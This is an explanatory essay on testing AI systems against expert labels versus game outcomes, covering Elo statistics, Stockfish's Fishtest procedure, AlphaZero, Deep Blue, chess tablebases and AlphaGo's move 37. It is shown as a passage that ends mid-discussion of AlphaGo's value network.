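# Game results as a test of AI beyond expert judgment, and why medicine is harder

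## Expert labels, game results and Elo ratings

Researchers evaluate an AI system by comparing its output with a standard, which in most fields is expert opinion. For example, a radiologist marks which scans show a tumour, and the system earns a point each time it gives the same answer. The answer treated as correct, here the radiologist's, is called the reference label. Some fields offer another standard, the outcome, such as whether a player wins the game or whether a patient is alive after 90 days. The outcome does not depend on what any expert thinks of the decision that led to it.

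The choice between the two standards matters most when a system may be better than the experts. Few people doubt that chess and Go programs have overtaken the best human players, because the programs beat them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) contrasts these programs with ones that sort images or sentences into categories. Researchers usually treat human annotations as the truth when they evaluate such classifiers, so they assume from the start that the human is superior to the machine.

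### Why agreement has a ceiling

In a hypothetical test of 100 chess positions, each with exactly one best move, a master finds that move in 70. A researcher who cannot tell which 70 are correct uses all 100 of the master's moves as reference labels. Four players then take the test.

| Player | Best moves found | Agreement with the master |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the master | 70 | 100 |
| A pupil who corrects ten of the master's errors and otherwise plays the same | 80 | 90 |
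| A perfect player | 100 | 70 |
| A weak player who repeats all 30 errors and misses 30 of the master's good moves | 40 | 70 |

The perfect player agrees with the master only where the master was right, so it scores 70. It may score less if some positions have several equally good moves, since it can pick a different one from the master. The pupil loses a point for every one of the master's errors that it corrects. I think the last two rows show the most serious problem for anyone trying to find a superhuman player, because the test gives perfect play the same score as play much worse than the master's.

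Real games show the same reversal. Maia-2 is a neural network that predicts which move a human of a given strength will play, and Stockfish is one of the strongest chess-playing programs. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, counted how often each program picked the move that a human had played online. In the best of three settings, Stockfish matched 40.4% of the moves on average and 44.6% in the group of strongest players. Maia-2 matched 53.3% on average and 53.9% in the strongest group. Using those strong players' moves as reference labels would therefore rank Maia-2 nine percentage points above Stockfish, even though Stockfish plays far better than any of those players.

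Researchers in this area don't make that mistake, because their aim was to predict human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which introduced the first Maia, explicitly separates how closely a system matches human output from how well it performs against an absolute standard. It also reports that Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and that stronger versions of Stockfish generally matched human moves better than weaker versions did. Agreement with human moves is therefore some evidence of skill, but it stops being a safe guide somewhere near the level of the people who supplied the labels.

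A better labeller lets a test measure higher levels of skill, but the labeller's own skill still limits what the test can measure. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, tested language models on 1,000 Go positions and counted a move as correct if it was among the candidates listed by KataGo, a strong Go engine. The smaller version of their own model scored 88.1%. A program built to imitate beginners scored 67.4%, which suggests that the test is lenient. A player stronger than KataGo would lose a point whenever it found a good move that KataGo had not listed. The researchers also had their model play whole games, where KataGo's evaluation of moves doesn't affect who wins.

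Experts also disagree. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images on the same rubric, and pairs of graders gave the same grade 57.6% of the time on average. When labels vary this much, a system's score depends heavily on whose labels the researcher used.

Disagreement does have one use, which Xu and Walder's paper works out. Suppose annotators are right with probability a, and one being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two of them are then both right at least a² of the time, so they agree at least that often, and a cannot exceed the square root of their agreement. For K annotators the bound on their average accuracy is

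U = √( (1/K²) × the sum of the agreement rates over all K² pairs ),

where each annotator also counts as a pair with himself, at an agreement of 1. For the four image graders this gives √((4 + 12 × 0.576)/16), or about 0.83. If every image has a correct grade, the average grader gave it at most 83% of the time.

The second half of the method uses the model's agreement with the pooled label (the majority vote, say) as a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. This bound holds if, when the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong answer. If the lower bound exceeds U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks and concluded that, under their assumptions, some existing models were very probably superhuman.

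So agreement data can sometimes show that a machine is better than a typical human, but this depends heavily on the proviso. A copy of the chess master violates it completely because the copy repeats every error, so the lower bound would put its accuracy at 100% when the truth is 70%. Models that learn from human labels may well pick up human errors, and it is hard to check how many without knowing the right answers. The method also compares a model with the average annotator, not the best one.

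Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead look for contradictions, such as a chess engine that gives opposite evaluations to two boards that are equivalent under the rules. At least one of the evaluations must be wrong, and a non-expert can see that. This method finds faults in a superhuman system, but a system free of contradictions could still be consistently wrong.

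### How a game of Go or chess ends

Two players, Black and White, play Go on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections, and Black goes first. Stones do not move, but a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each side then counts the points its stones occupy plus the empty points they surround, and the higher total wins. White gets 7.5 extra points under these rules for moving second, and the half point prevents ties.

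FIDE's *Article 1*, which opens the International Chess Federation's laws, defines the aim of chess as placing the opponent's king "under attack" so that the opponent has no legal move. This is checkmate and wins the game. The game is a draw if neither side can possibly give checkmate, and there are several other ways to draw.

Under both sets of rules, the result depends on the final position and not on how good the moves seemed, so a player can win even if every move looked absurd to the commentators. The natural summary of many games is the win rate, which is the number of wins plus half the number of draws, divided by the number of games.

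### Elo ratings

A win rate describes one pairing. To put many players on one scale, chess uses a system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, in which each player has a number and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between them. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, so it is the win rate that A should reach against B in the long run. Writing p for it and solving for the difference in ratings gives the inverse:

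R_A − R_B = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) ).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

A player who scores 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so the player's lead is 400 × 0.176, or about 70 rating points. A lead of 10 rating points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4%, which is 14 or 15 points more than an even score over a thousand games.

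Official chess ratings differ slightly from the formula. FIDE's regulations (2023) use a printed table, in which a 60% score corresponds to a rating difference of 72 points instead of the formula's 70. An older FIDE handbook note, *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives the formula as a close approximation to the tables then in use.

After a game the rating moves according to the surprise in the result:

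new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

Here S_A is the actual score (1, 0.5 or 0) and K scales the rating change. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. A player with K = 10 and an expected score of 0.6 gains 4 points for a win, loses 1 for a draw and loses 6 for a defeat. If a player's rating is too low, they keep scoring higher than expected, and the rating rises until their actual and expected scores match on average.

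Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would therefore change no prediction. A rating of 2800 has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. An engine rated 2800 on a list of engines and a grandmaster rated 2800 on the FIDE list may differ enormously in strength, and comparing them requires games between members of the two pools.

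A program's Elo rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues note that the rating can rise just because the testers add many copies of an opponent the program beats, and that Elo has no predictive power when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A similar problem has also occurred in human chess. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) describes how Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, won 11 out of 11 games against opponents rated 2250 or lower and gained about nine points. FIDE then counted any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. FIDE's table gives an expected score of 0.92 at that gap, so each win earned 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. FIDE has since abolished the limit for players rated 2650 and above.

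### How many games a claim needs

Showing that one program is 10 Elo points stronger than another takes far more games than most people would guess. The calculation below works for any average of repeated trials, including the death rate among patients.

Let two players meet n times, with no draws, so that each game gives A a score of 0 or 1. If A's true expected score is p, the variance of a single game is p(1 − p). For players close in strength this is very nearly 0.25. Call it σ². Provided that the games are independent, the average score over n games has a standard deviation of σ/√n. (Two programs that always choose the same move in the same position would just replay one game, and the repeats would add nothing.)

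The tester faces two possible errors. One is to announce a difference between equals. The average score of equal players strays more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5 in 5% of matches, so a tester who announces a difference only beyond that distance makes this error one time in twenty. This is the 5% significance level. The other error is to miss a real difference. If A's true score is 0.5 + δ, then in 80% of matches the observed average is higher than 0.5 + δ minus 0.84 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, therefore requires

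δ − 0.84σ/√n = 1.96σ/√n.

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² = 7.84 × σ²/δ².

For a lead of 10 Elo points, δ is 0.0144 and σ² is 0.25, so about 9,500 games are needed. The number of games is inversely proportional to δ², so halving δ quadruples it.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score | Games needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
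| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |

Draws reduce the number of games needed, because a draw scores halfway between a win and a loss and so adds little noise. If a share d of the games between equal players are drawn, σ² falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − d). When half the games are drawn, detecting the same difference in score takes half as many games as it would with no draws.

Patients require one adjustment. Equal players have a known expected score of 0.5, whereas in a trial of two treatments the researchers have to measure the death rate in both groups, p₁ and p₂, and both measurements are noisy. The variances add up, and each group needs

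n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, for example. Recruiting those 12,000 patients is much harder than having two programs play 12,000 games on a computer, which can run unattended.

### What makes an outcome clean

Games suit this kind of test because their results have several convenient properties at once, and it helps to list them separately, since other fields often have some and lack the rest. A clean outcome is one that meets six conditions:

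1. Rules decide the result, not graders. Checkmate counts whether or not a grandmaster approves of the moves that led to it.
2. The result becomes visible whatever the player chose. A bank, by contrast, never learns whether the applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan.
3. The result comes soon, usually within hours.
4. The players can repeat the test from the same start. They can set up the position again and try the other move.
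5. The testers control the conditions. Both sides play under the same rules with agreed time limits, and they can swap colours, so a difference in results comes from the players.
6. A loss harms no one, and a tester can let a doubtful idea lose a thousand times.

The first condition alone removes the ceiling, because an expert's errors can't count against the player if no expert supplies the answer. The other conditions determine whether anyone can collect enough results and trust the comparison. Even when all of them hold, a clear result reflects the whole game rather than any single decision in it, so judging AlphaGo's famous move 37 requires evidence beyond the fact that AlphaGo won.

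### Elo ratings from human votes

Elo ratings can be calculated from any list of winners and losers, however the winners were decided, so a test that uses them isn't necessarily as objective as chess.

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, is the best-known case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe the procedure in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The visitor sees the models' names only after voting. The site turns the votes into ratings. It first used Elo's updating rule, but that rule handles results one at a time, so the ratings shifted with the order of the votes. According to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the site moved to the closely related Bradley–Terry model to get more stable results.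 This model fits all the ratings together.

Arena's arithmetic is essentially that of chess, and a lead of 100 points still means an expected score of 64%. Here the score is how often visitors prefer the higher-rated model's answer, with a tie counted as half. Arena fails the first condition because a grader decides every result, so its ratings still depend on human judgment. It does rather well on the other conditions, since the verdict comes at once, the voting is blind, and a bad answer in a test conversation rarely hurts anyone.

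*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cites the model's Arena rating as evidence of human preference, which seems right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims more, that the aggregate of votes "reveals true model quality". That does not follow, because people can prefer one answer to another when both are wrong. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) gives an example in which one worked solution to a mathematical problem was preferred to another, though both end in the wrong answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. This is probably too sweeping, since users can often tell whether a program runs or a recipe makes sense, but it fits questions whose answers users cannot check, and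 users would often be unable to check superhuman answers.

Votes can also be manipulated in ways that chess results can't, because supporters don't decide who wins a chess game. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues suggesting that hostile voters can raise a model's Arena ranking.

The most direct evidence that votes depend on the voter comes from votes on models that did not change. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions. The share of "both are bad" verdicts averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose over time among votes by the same visitor, and the rise persisted when the researchers allowed for the language and difficulty of the requests.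 They attribute it to people becoming used to better chatbots and expecting more.

The rankings, however, held steady. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so the drift is no reason to distrust Arena's ranking as a record of what people prefer. But a stable ranking does not show which models are right, because voters who always favoured the more confident of two wrong answers would also produce one.

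## Chess: engine matches and solved endings

Volunteers develop Stockfish, and a typical improvement adds only an Elo point or two. Nobody could see a difference that small by looking at the moves, so the developers have the changed program play thousands of games against the old one. The games run on computers that other volunteers lend to a testing system called Fishtest.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

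White scores about 54 to 56% in chess, according to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), so both programs need to play White equally often. Some openings also favour one side more than others do. Fishtest deals with both problems by arranging games in pairs. Both games start from the same position, a few moves into an opening, and the programs swap colours for the second. If White wins both games because the position favours it, the pair ends 1–1 and neither program gains.

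A pair of games can end in five ways, with 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points for the changed program. Fishtest bases its statistics on counts of these five results. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, this saves a lot of testing compared with counting wins, draws and losses one game at a time. Fishtest also checks statistically for computers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

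The number of games depends on the results, because the developers use a sequential probability ratio test. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* explains this test as a way to reach a decision with the fewest games on average. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds nothing and that it adds two points. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how many times more probable they are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The change passes when this ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails when it drops to 1/19. With these bounds, a change that adds nothing passes about 5% of the time, and a change that adds two points fails about 5% of the time. Fishtest reports the natural logarithm of the ratio, so the bounds appear as +2.94 and −2.94.

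The two points are in a unit called normalised Elo, which measures a lead relative to the noise in the results:

e = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5)/σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of one game's score, estimated from the pairs. Without draws σ is 0.5, and for small leads e then equals the ordinary Elo difference. If the hypotheses are e₀ and e₁, the logarithm of the ratio after n games is approximately

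n × (e₁ − e₀) × (e − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4².

The last factor in the numerator is the distance of the observed lead from the halfway point between the hypotheses. When the true lead is close to halfway, the results favour neither hypothesis and the test can go on for a very long time. With hypotheses of 0 and 2, though, this approximation gives an average of about 160,000 games to reject a worthless change, half as many as a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need.

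Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that look unpromising. A change tested this way, dated 19 April 2026, replaced one fixed number in the rule for this with a set of numbers that depend on the search depth. In the first stage, each program had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and the test stopped after 677,344 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026).

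| Points for the changed program | Pairs of games |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,018 |
| ½ | 79,669 |
| 1 | 174,166 |
| 1½ | 80,673 |
| 2 | 2,146 |

The changed program won 175,301 games, lost 174,041 and drew 328,002. That is 1,260 more wins than losses, an average score of 50.093% and an ordinary Elo lead of 0.65 points. The pair counts give a σ of 0.256, so the normalised lead is 1.26. With these numbers the formula gives 2.97, the same value Fishtest reported when it stopped the test. If the developers had treated all the games as independent, σ would have been 0.359 and they would have needed about twice as many games for the same evidence. A game at this speed takes about half a minute, so a single processor core would have needed 235 days for this stage.

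Changes that pass then go to a second stage, with 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move and hypotheses of 0.5 and 2.5 points. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the same values for Stockfish and suggests a wider pair, 0 and 10, for most weaker engines. The April change did better with more time. It won 11,988 of 46,470 games and lost 11,651, a lead of about 2.5 ordinary Elo points, and passed. A third, slower test of 58,986 games checked only that the change did no harm. The three tests took 782,800 games in total.

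A worthless change can still pass by luck. With five attempts at the first stage, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once, and the FAQ limits each idea to four or five tries. According to the FAQ, the estimated gains of successful changes are also too high on average, because lucky changes are more likely to pass. The developers therefore measure progress by testing whole versions against each other, and the total gain measured this way is usually smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

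Code simplifications have an easier test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25 points, because they only have to avoid making the program weaker. One from February 2026, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260213-0615* (2026), passed its slower test after 233,772 games, with 59,502 wins and 59,499 losses. Human reviewers can still reject a change that passes its tests, for instance because it adds too much complexity, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. They judge the code and leave the quality of the chess to the game results.

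The latest release is Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. The Stockfish developers report that it gains up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. They had reported a gain of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 over Stockfish 17.

### Draws and unbalanced openings

Those gains would look much smaller if the games started from ordinary, balanced openings, because more of them would be draws. Draws pull the average score towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo difference. If 90% of the games are draws, a program that wins all the others scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points.

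Strong engines do draw that often. In a forum post, *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski reported a match of 400 games at one minute each between Stockfish 17 and 17.1, and 391 were draws. The older version won seven of the other nine. This is no evidence against the Stockfish developers' reported gain of up to 20 Elo points for 17.1. Equal players would split nine decisive games 7–2 or more unevenly about 18% of the time, and even if 17.1 had won all nine, its lead would have been only about eight points.

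Game results become less useful for comparing chess players as both players get stronger. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If they are right, two perfect programs would draw every game. A program that makes a rare mistake would also draw nearly all its games against a perfect one, unless its opponent could reach positions in which the mistake loses the game.

Unbalanced openings produce such positions. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines, collects openings from games between people rated at least 2200 and keeps those that an engine scores as roughly one pawn better for White. White is then close to the border between a draw and a win, so a small mistake by either side can change the result. Each program plays both colours, so White's advantage favours neither. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, Pohl had Stockfish 16 play another engine, Torch 1, from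 several sets of openings, with 1,000 games for each set shown here.

| Openings | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Stockfish's Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced, first set | 64 | 916 | 20 | 52.2% | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 78 | 911 | 11 | 53.4% | 24 |
| Unbalanced, a set from Fishtest | 375 | 470 | 155 | 61.0% | 78 |
| More unbalanced | 430 | 329 | 241 | 59.5% | 67 |

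Draws reduce both the lead and the noise, so fewer draws don't necessarily make a better test. In Pohl's results, they do. By the sample-size formula from the first section, showing that Stockfish is the stronger engine takes about 330 or 150 games with the two balanced sets and about 80 with the Fishtest set, even before any reduction from pairing. But White's advantage can be too large, as in the last row of the table. White then wins both games of many pairs, and those pairs don't help show which engine is better.

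Pohl's *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021) announced that Fishtest had switched to one of his sets and that he expected the share of draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%. In the April 2026 test it was 48%. The proposal for the switch acknowledged that the new openings would somewhat favour changes that do well in sharp positions, with unpredictable results. One complaint, a discussion titled *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, drew the reply that the developers were monitoring the matter but saw no urgent need to change. The Fishtest FAQ nevertheless calls unbalanced openings "definitely better" for engine tests, based on 60,000-game matches between two copies of Stockfish with different amounts of time. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) also uses them. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes a final between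 Stockfish and Lc0 in which some of the openings came from Pohl's collection.

An Elo lead between two engines therefore depends partly on the openings. A contributor to the forum thread *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* cites a slow test in which Stockfish 16 won twelve times as many games as it lost against Stockfish 15. Its lead was just under ten Elo points, compared with about 50 from unbalanced openings.

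### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known engine match has the same problem with draws. AlphaZero is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by self-play, starting from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, report a match of 1,000 games against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 TCEC. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, which leaves 839 draws. Its win rate was

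(155 + 839/2)/1000 = 57.45%,

and the Elo difference is

400 × log10(0.5745/0.4255) ≈ 52 points.

The 95% margin of error on AlphaZero's 52-point lead runs from about 44 to 60 points, so chance can't explain the lead. Draws make it look small for such a one-sided match. Without them, AlphaZero would have scored 96% and led by about 565 points, but that figure isn't an Elo difference in the usual sense. Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi and Go. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, and a score of 91.2% corresponds to a lead of about 400 points.

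Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, but the programs ran on different hardware. Stockfish used 44 ordinary processor cores and could not use the specialised chips that ran AlphaZero's neural network. There is no neutral way to equalise two such machines, so strictly speaking the result compares two combinations of program and computer. The researchers also varied the conditions. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when the games started from common human openings or from the TCEC's openings, and when it faced a newer Stockfish or one with a strong library of opening moves. It is therefore unlikely that AlphaZero won because of a lucky choice of conditions.

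Some of AlphaZero's play contradicted what experts taught. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu says that moves such as bringing the king to the centre of the board go against shogi theory and look dangerous to a human. A grader who followed the theory would have marked these moves as mistakes.

*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, a version that is now outdated. Today's Stockfish evaluates positions with its own neural network, which its developers train on positions scored by Leela, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach.

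### Deep Blue and six games

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won two games, lost one and drew three. Its score of 58.3% corresponds to an Elo lead of 58 points, slightly more than AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish.

Six games are far too few to measure the difference in strength between Deep Blue and Kasparov. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games on average, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, and Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win was the narrowest possible. Within a 95% margin of error, the computer could have been anywhere from roughly 140 rating points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger.

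Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov showed that a computer could beat the world champion over six games, which is why Silver and colleagues call it a landmark. It couldn't show which was the better player, and IBM retired the machine without a rematch. The case that engines are stronger than people rests on the two decades of steady progress that followed.

### Why engine ratings are not human ratings

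Top chess engines have higher ratings than any person has reached, but the two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable because they come from separate pools of players. On Pohl's list, the engine Stormphrax 7.0 has 3403 points, while no human has ever had an official rating of 2900. That list is based on 60,000 pairs of games, all between engines.

The two scales are spaced differently, so adding a constant to every engine's rating would not line them up. The same two engines can be 15 or 78 points apart depending on the openings. Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, points out that a new top engine gets a much higher rating when more of its games start from unbalanced positions. Pohl's list also counts each pair of games as a single result, which stretches the differences further. A 100-point gap on that list means something different from a 100-point gap between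 two grandmasters.

Matches between people and engines could in principle link their rating scales, but engines are now too strong for this to work well. If a grandmaster loses every game, the Elo formula gives an infinite difference. If he draws one game in 100 and loses the rest, the estimated gap is about 920 points, and a second draw lowers it to about 800. So nobody can say precisely how many points separate engines from people.

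### Solving positions backwards

A match measures a player's strength, but even a million games don't establish whether a particular move was correct. However, for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the two kings, programmers have computed the result under perfect play and stored it in a database called a tablebase.

A computer builds one by working backwards from the end of the game:

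1. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move and every stalemate (no legal move, but no check) as a draw.
3. It looks for positions in which the side to move has at least one move to a position that is lost for the opponent. These are wins.
4. It looks for positions in which every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. These are losses.
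5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new. All remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the computer has to solve the smaller endings first. It also records how many moves each win takes, assuming the winner chooses the shortest win and the loser delays it as long as possible.

In an ending with a white king and rook against a lone black king, Black is in checkmate when the white king is on b6, the black king on b8 and the rook on h8. One move earlier, with the rook on h1 and White to play, White wins in one move by playing the rook to h8. On Black's turn before that, the black king is on a8 and its only legal move is to b8, so Black has lost here too. If the white king was on c6 before that, with White to play, White wins in two moves by starting with king to b6. The computer applies the same reasoning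 to every position on its list.

A tablebase gives the result of a solved ending without a grader, and that result doesn't depend on how strong the players are. It can therefore check each move by a grandmaster or an engine separately and identify every move that gives up a win or a draw.

### Two bishops against a knight

Tablebases have shown that experts were wrong about whole classes of positions. One such class is king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up for the weaker side, with the knight one square diagonally in from a corner and the king close by. For more than a century players wrongly regarded it as a draw.

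In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, used a computer to solve the ending of two bishops against a knight. The bishops win from nearly every position, and the set-up of Kling and Horwitz only delays the win. With best play on both sides, White can need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate.

Games between humans could hardly have exposed this error. Nobody knew how to win with the bishops, so players drew these endings, and the draws seemed to confirm the textbooks. A win rate shows which of the available players is better, but they may all share the same blind spot. Thompson's computation avoided this problem because it covered every possible move, including those no human had thought to try.

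His discovery also conflicted with the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw when both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This ending has no pawns, so if the win takes 66 moves, the defender can claim a draw first. Later in the 1980s FIDE raised the limit to 75 moves for this ending and a few others. But computers kept finding longer wins, including one of 243 moves that Lewis Stiller found in 1991 in an ending with a rook and a knight against two knights. In 1992 FIDE went back to fifty moves for all positions.

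The longest of these positions were draws under the old rule, became wins for a few years, and are draws again today, though only the rules changed. No expert needs to judge the result of a chess game, but only because people agreed beforehand on what counts as a win or a draw, and they considered practical matters such as how long a player should have to defend. This does no harm when two programs play under the same rules, but a move is correct only relative to a set of rules, and more than one set is in use. In correspondence chess, where players may consult tablebases, the international federation lets them claim a tablebase win even if it would take more than fifty moves, so a position that is a draw in a tournament hall can be a win by correspondence.

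## AlphaGo's move 37

No tablebase can settle an argument about a move from the middle of a Go game, because there are too many possible games. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so the number of possible games has about 360 digits. The most famous such argument is about a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built before AlphaZero. On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo played the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles. Experts thought its 37th move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and people have cited the move ever since as proof that a machine can find ideas that masters miss.

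### The shoulder hit

Go players name each point by its column letter (skipping I) and row number. Lee, playing White, had just put a stone on Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered at P10, on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and towards the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit. White normally replies by extending parallel to the edge, which gives White territory at the side and Black a row of stones facing the middle of the board.

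Teachers consider this exchange fair against a stone on the third line, because White's stones have only two rows of points behind them. On the fourth line White gets three rows, and players learned that this was too much to give away. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who also studies chess, wrote *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) within two days of the game, before the third one began. He says P10 first struck him as a beginner's move, because White could firm up the whole right side by replying at Q10.

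Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the top professional rank, 9 dan, at first suspected that the move had been relayed incorrectly. According to Regan, he thought P7 more normal because it would support Black's stones in the lower right. He later called P10 creative and unique. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread started by emeraldemon, one player reported seeing comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at a move by AlphaGo, possibly this one. Another cited Takemiya, also 9 dan, as a precedent, because he used to play even further from the edge and let his opponents have territory on the fourth line while he built a huge centre.

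Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had advised its developers since then. He also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful and "not a human move". If Fan Hui had supplied reference labels, his label for P10 would have depended on whether he gave it immediately or ten seconds later.

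Accounts of how long Lee thought about his reply range from just under 15 minutes to Regan's figure of more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. He chose P11, and White never got Q10, which AlphaGo took at move 63. AlphaGo played Redmond's P7 at move 69, and Lee resigned after move 211.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google stated after the match that, based on its data, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. This number is only an estimate of what people do. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning separately, so a move that a human would almost never play can still have a high estimated chance of winning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo page shortens the figure to a "1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which is easy to misread as meaning that AlphaGo itself would rarely play the move in this position, or that it rated the move as very risky.

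AlphaGo's estimates of human play come from its policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained this network for the version that beat Fan Hui. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet server, all played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan there. For each position in the training set, they adjusted the network to raise the probability of the move the human had played. When they tested the network on positions not used in training, the move it gave the highest probability was the one the human had played in 57.0% of cases.

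That 57.0% measures agreement, like the tests in the first section. The policy network learned which moves people play, but this training didn't teach it whether those moves were good. The "human" in Google's statement is therefore someone like the strong players on that server. The 1-in-10,000 estimate is extrapolated from other positions, and a neural network's very small probabilities can easily be wrong by a large factor.

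Even as a rough figure, 1 in 10,000 is very low. There were 36 stones on the board and about 325 empty points, so a random choice would have landed on P10 about 30 times as often. Most moves with such a low probability are terrible, which is why people avoid them. The figure measures how surprising the move was, not whether it was right.

### How AlphaGo could still choose it

DeepMind's researchers also trained the policy network by self-play. They had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The resulting second network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people.

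They then used self-play games to train a value network, which looks at a position and predicts who will win. The quantity it estimates is

v(s) = the average result z from position s when both sides play by the policy p,

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A value of 0 means an even chance, and a value of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning. No expert supplies any of these results.

The researchers first trained the network on all the positions from complete human games, labelling each position with the game's final result. The network memorised the games, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on new ones. A single result shared by a couple of hundred positions gives little information about any one of them. The researchers solved the problem by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each, which made the two errors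 almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

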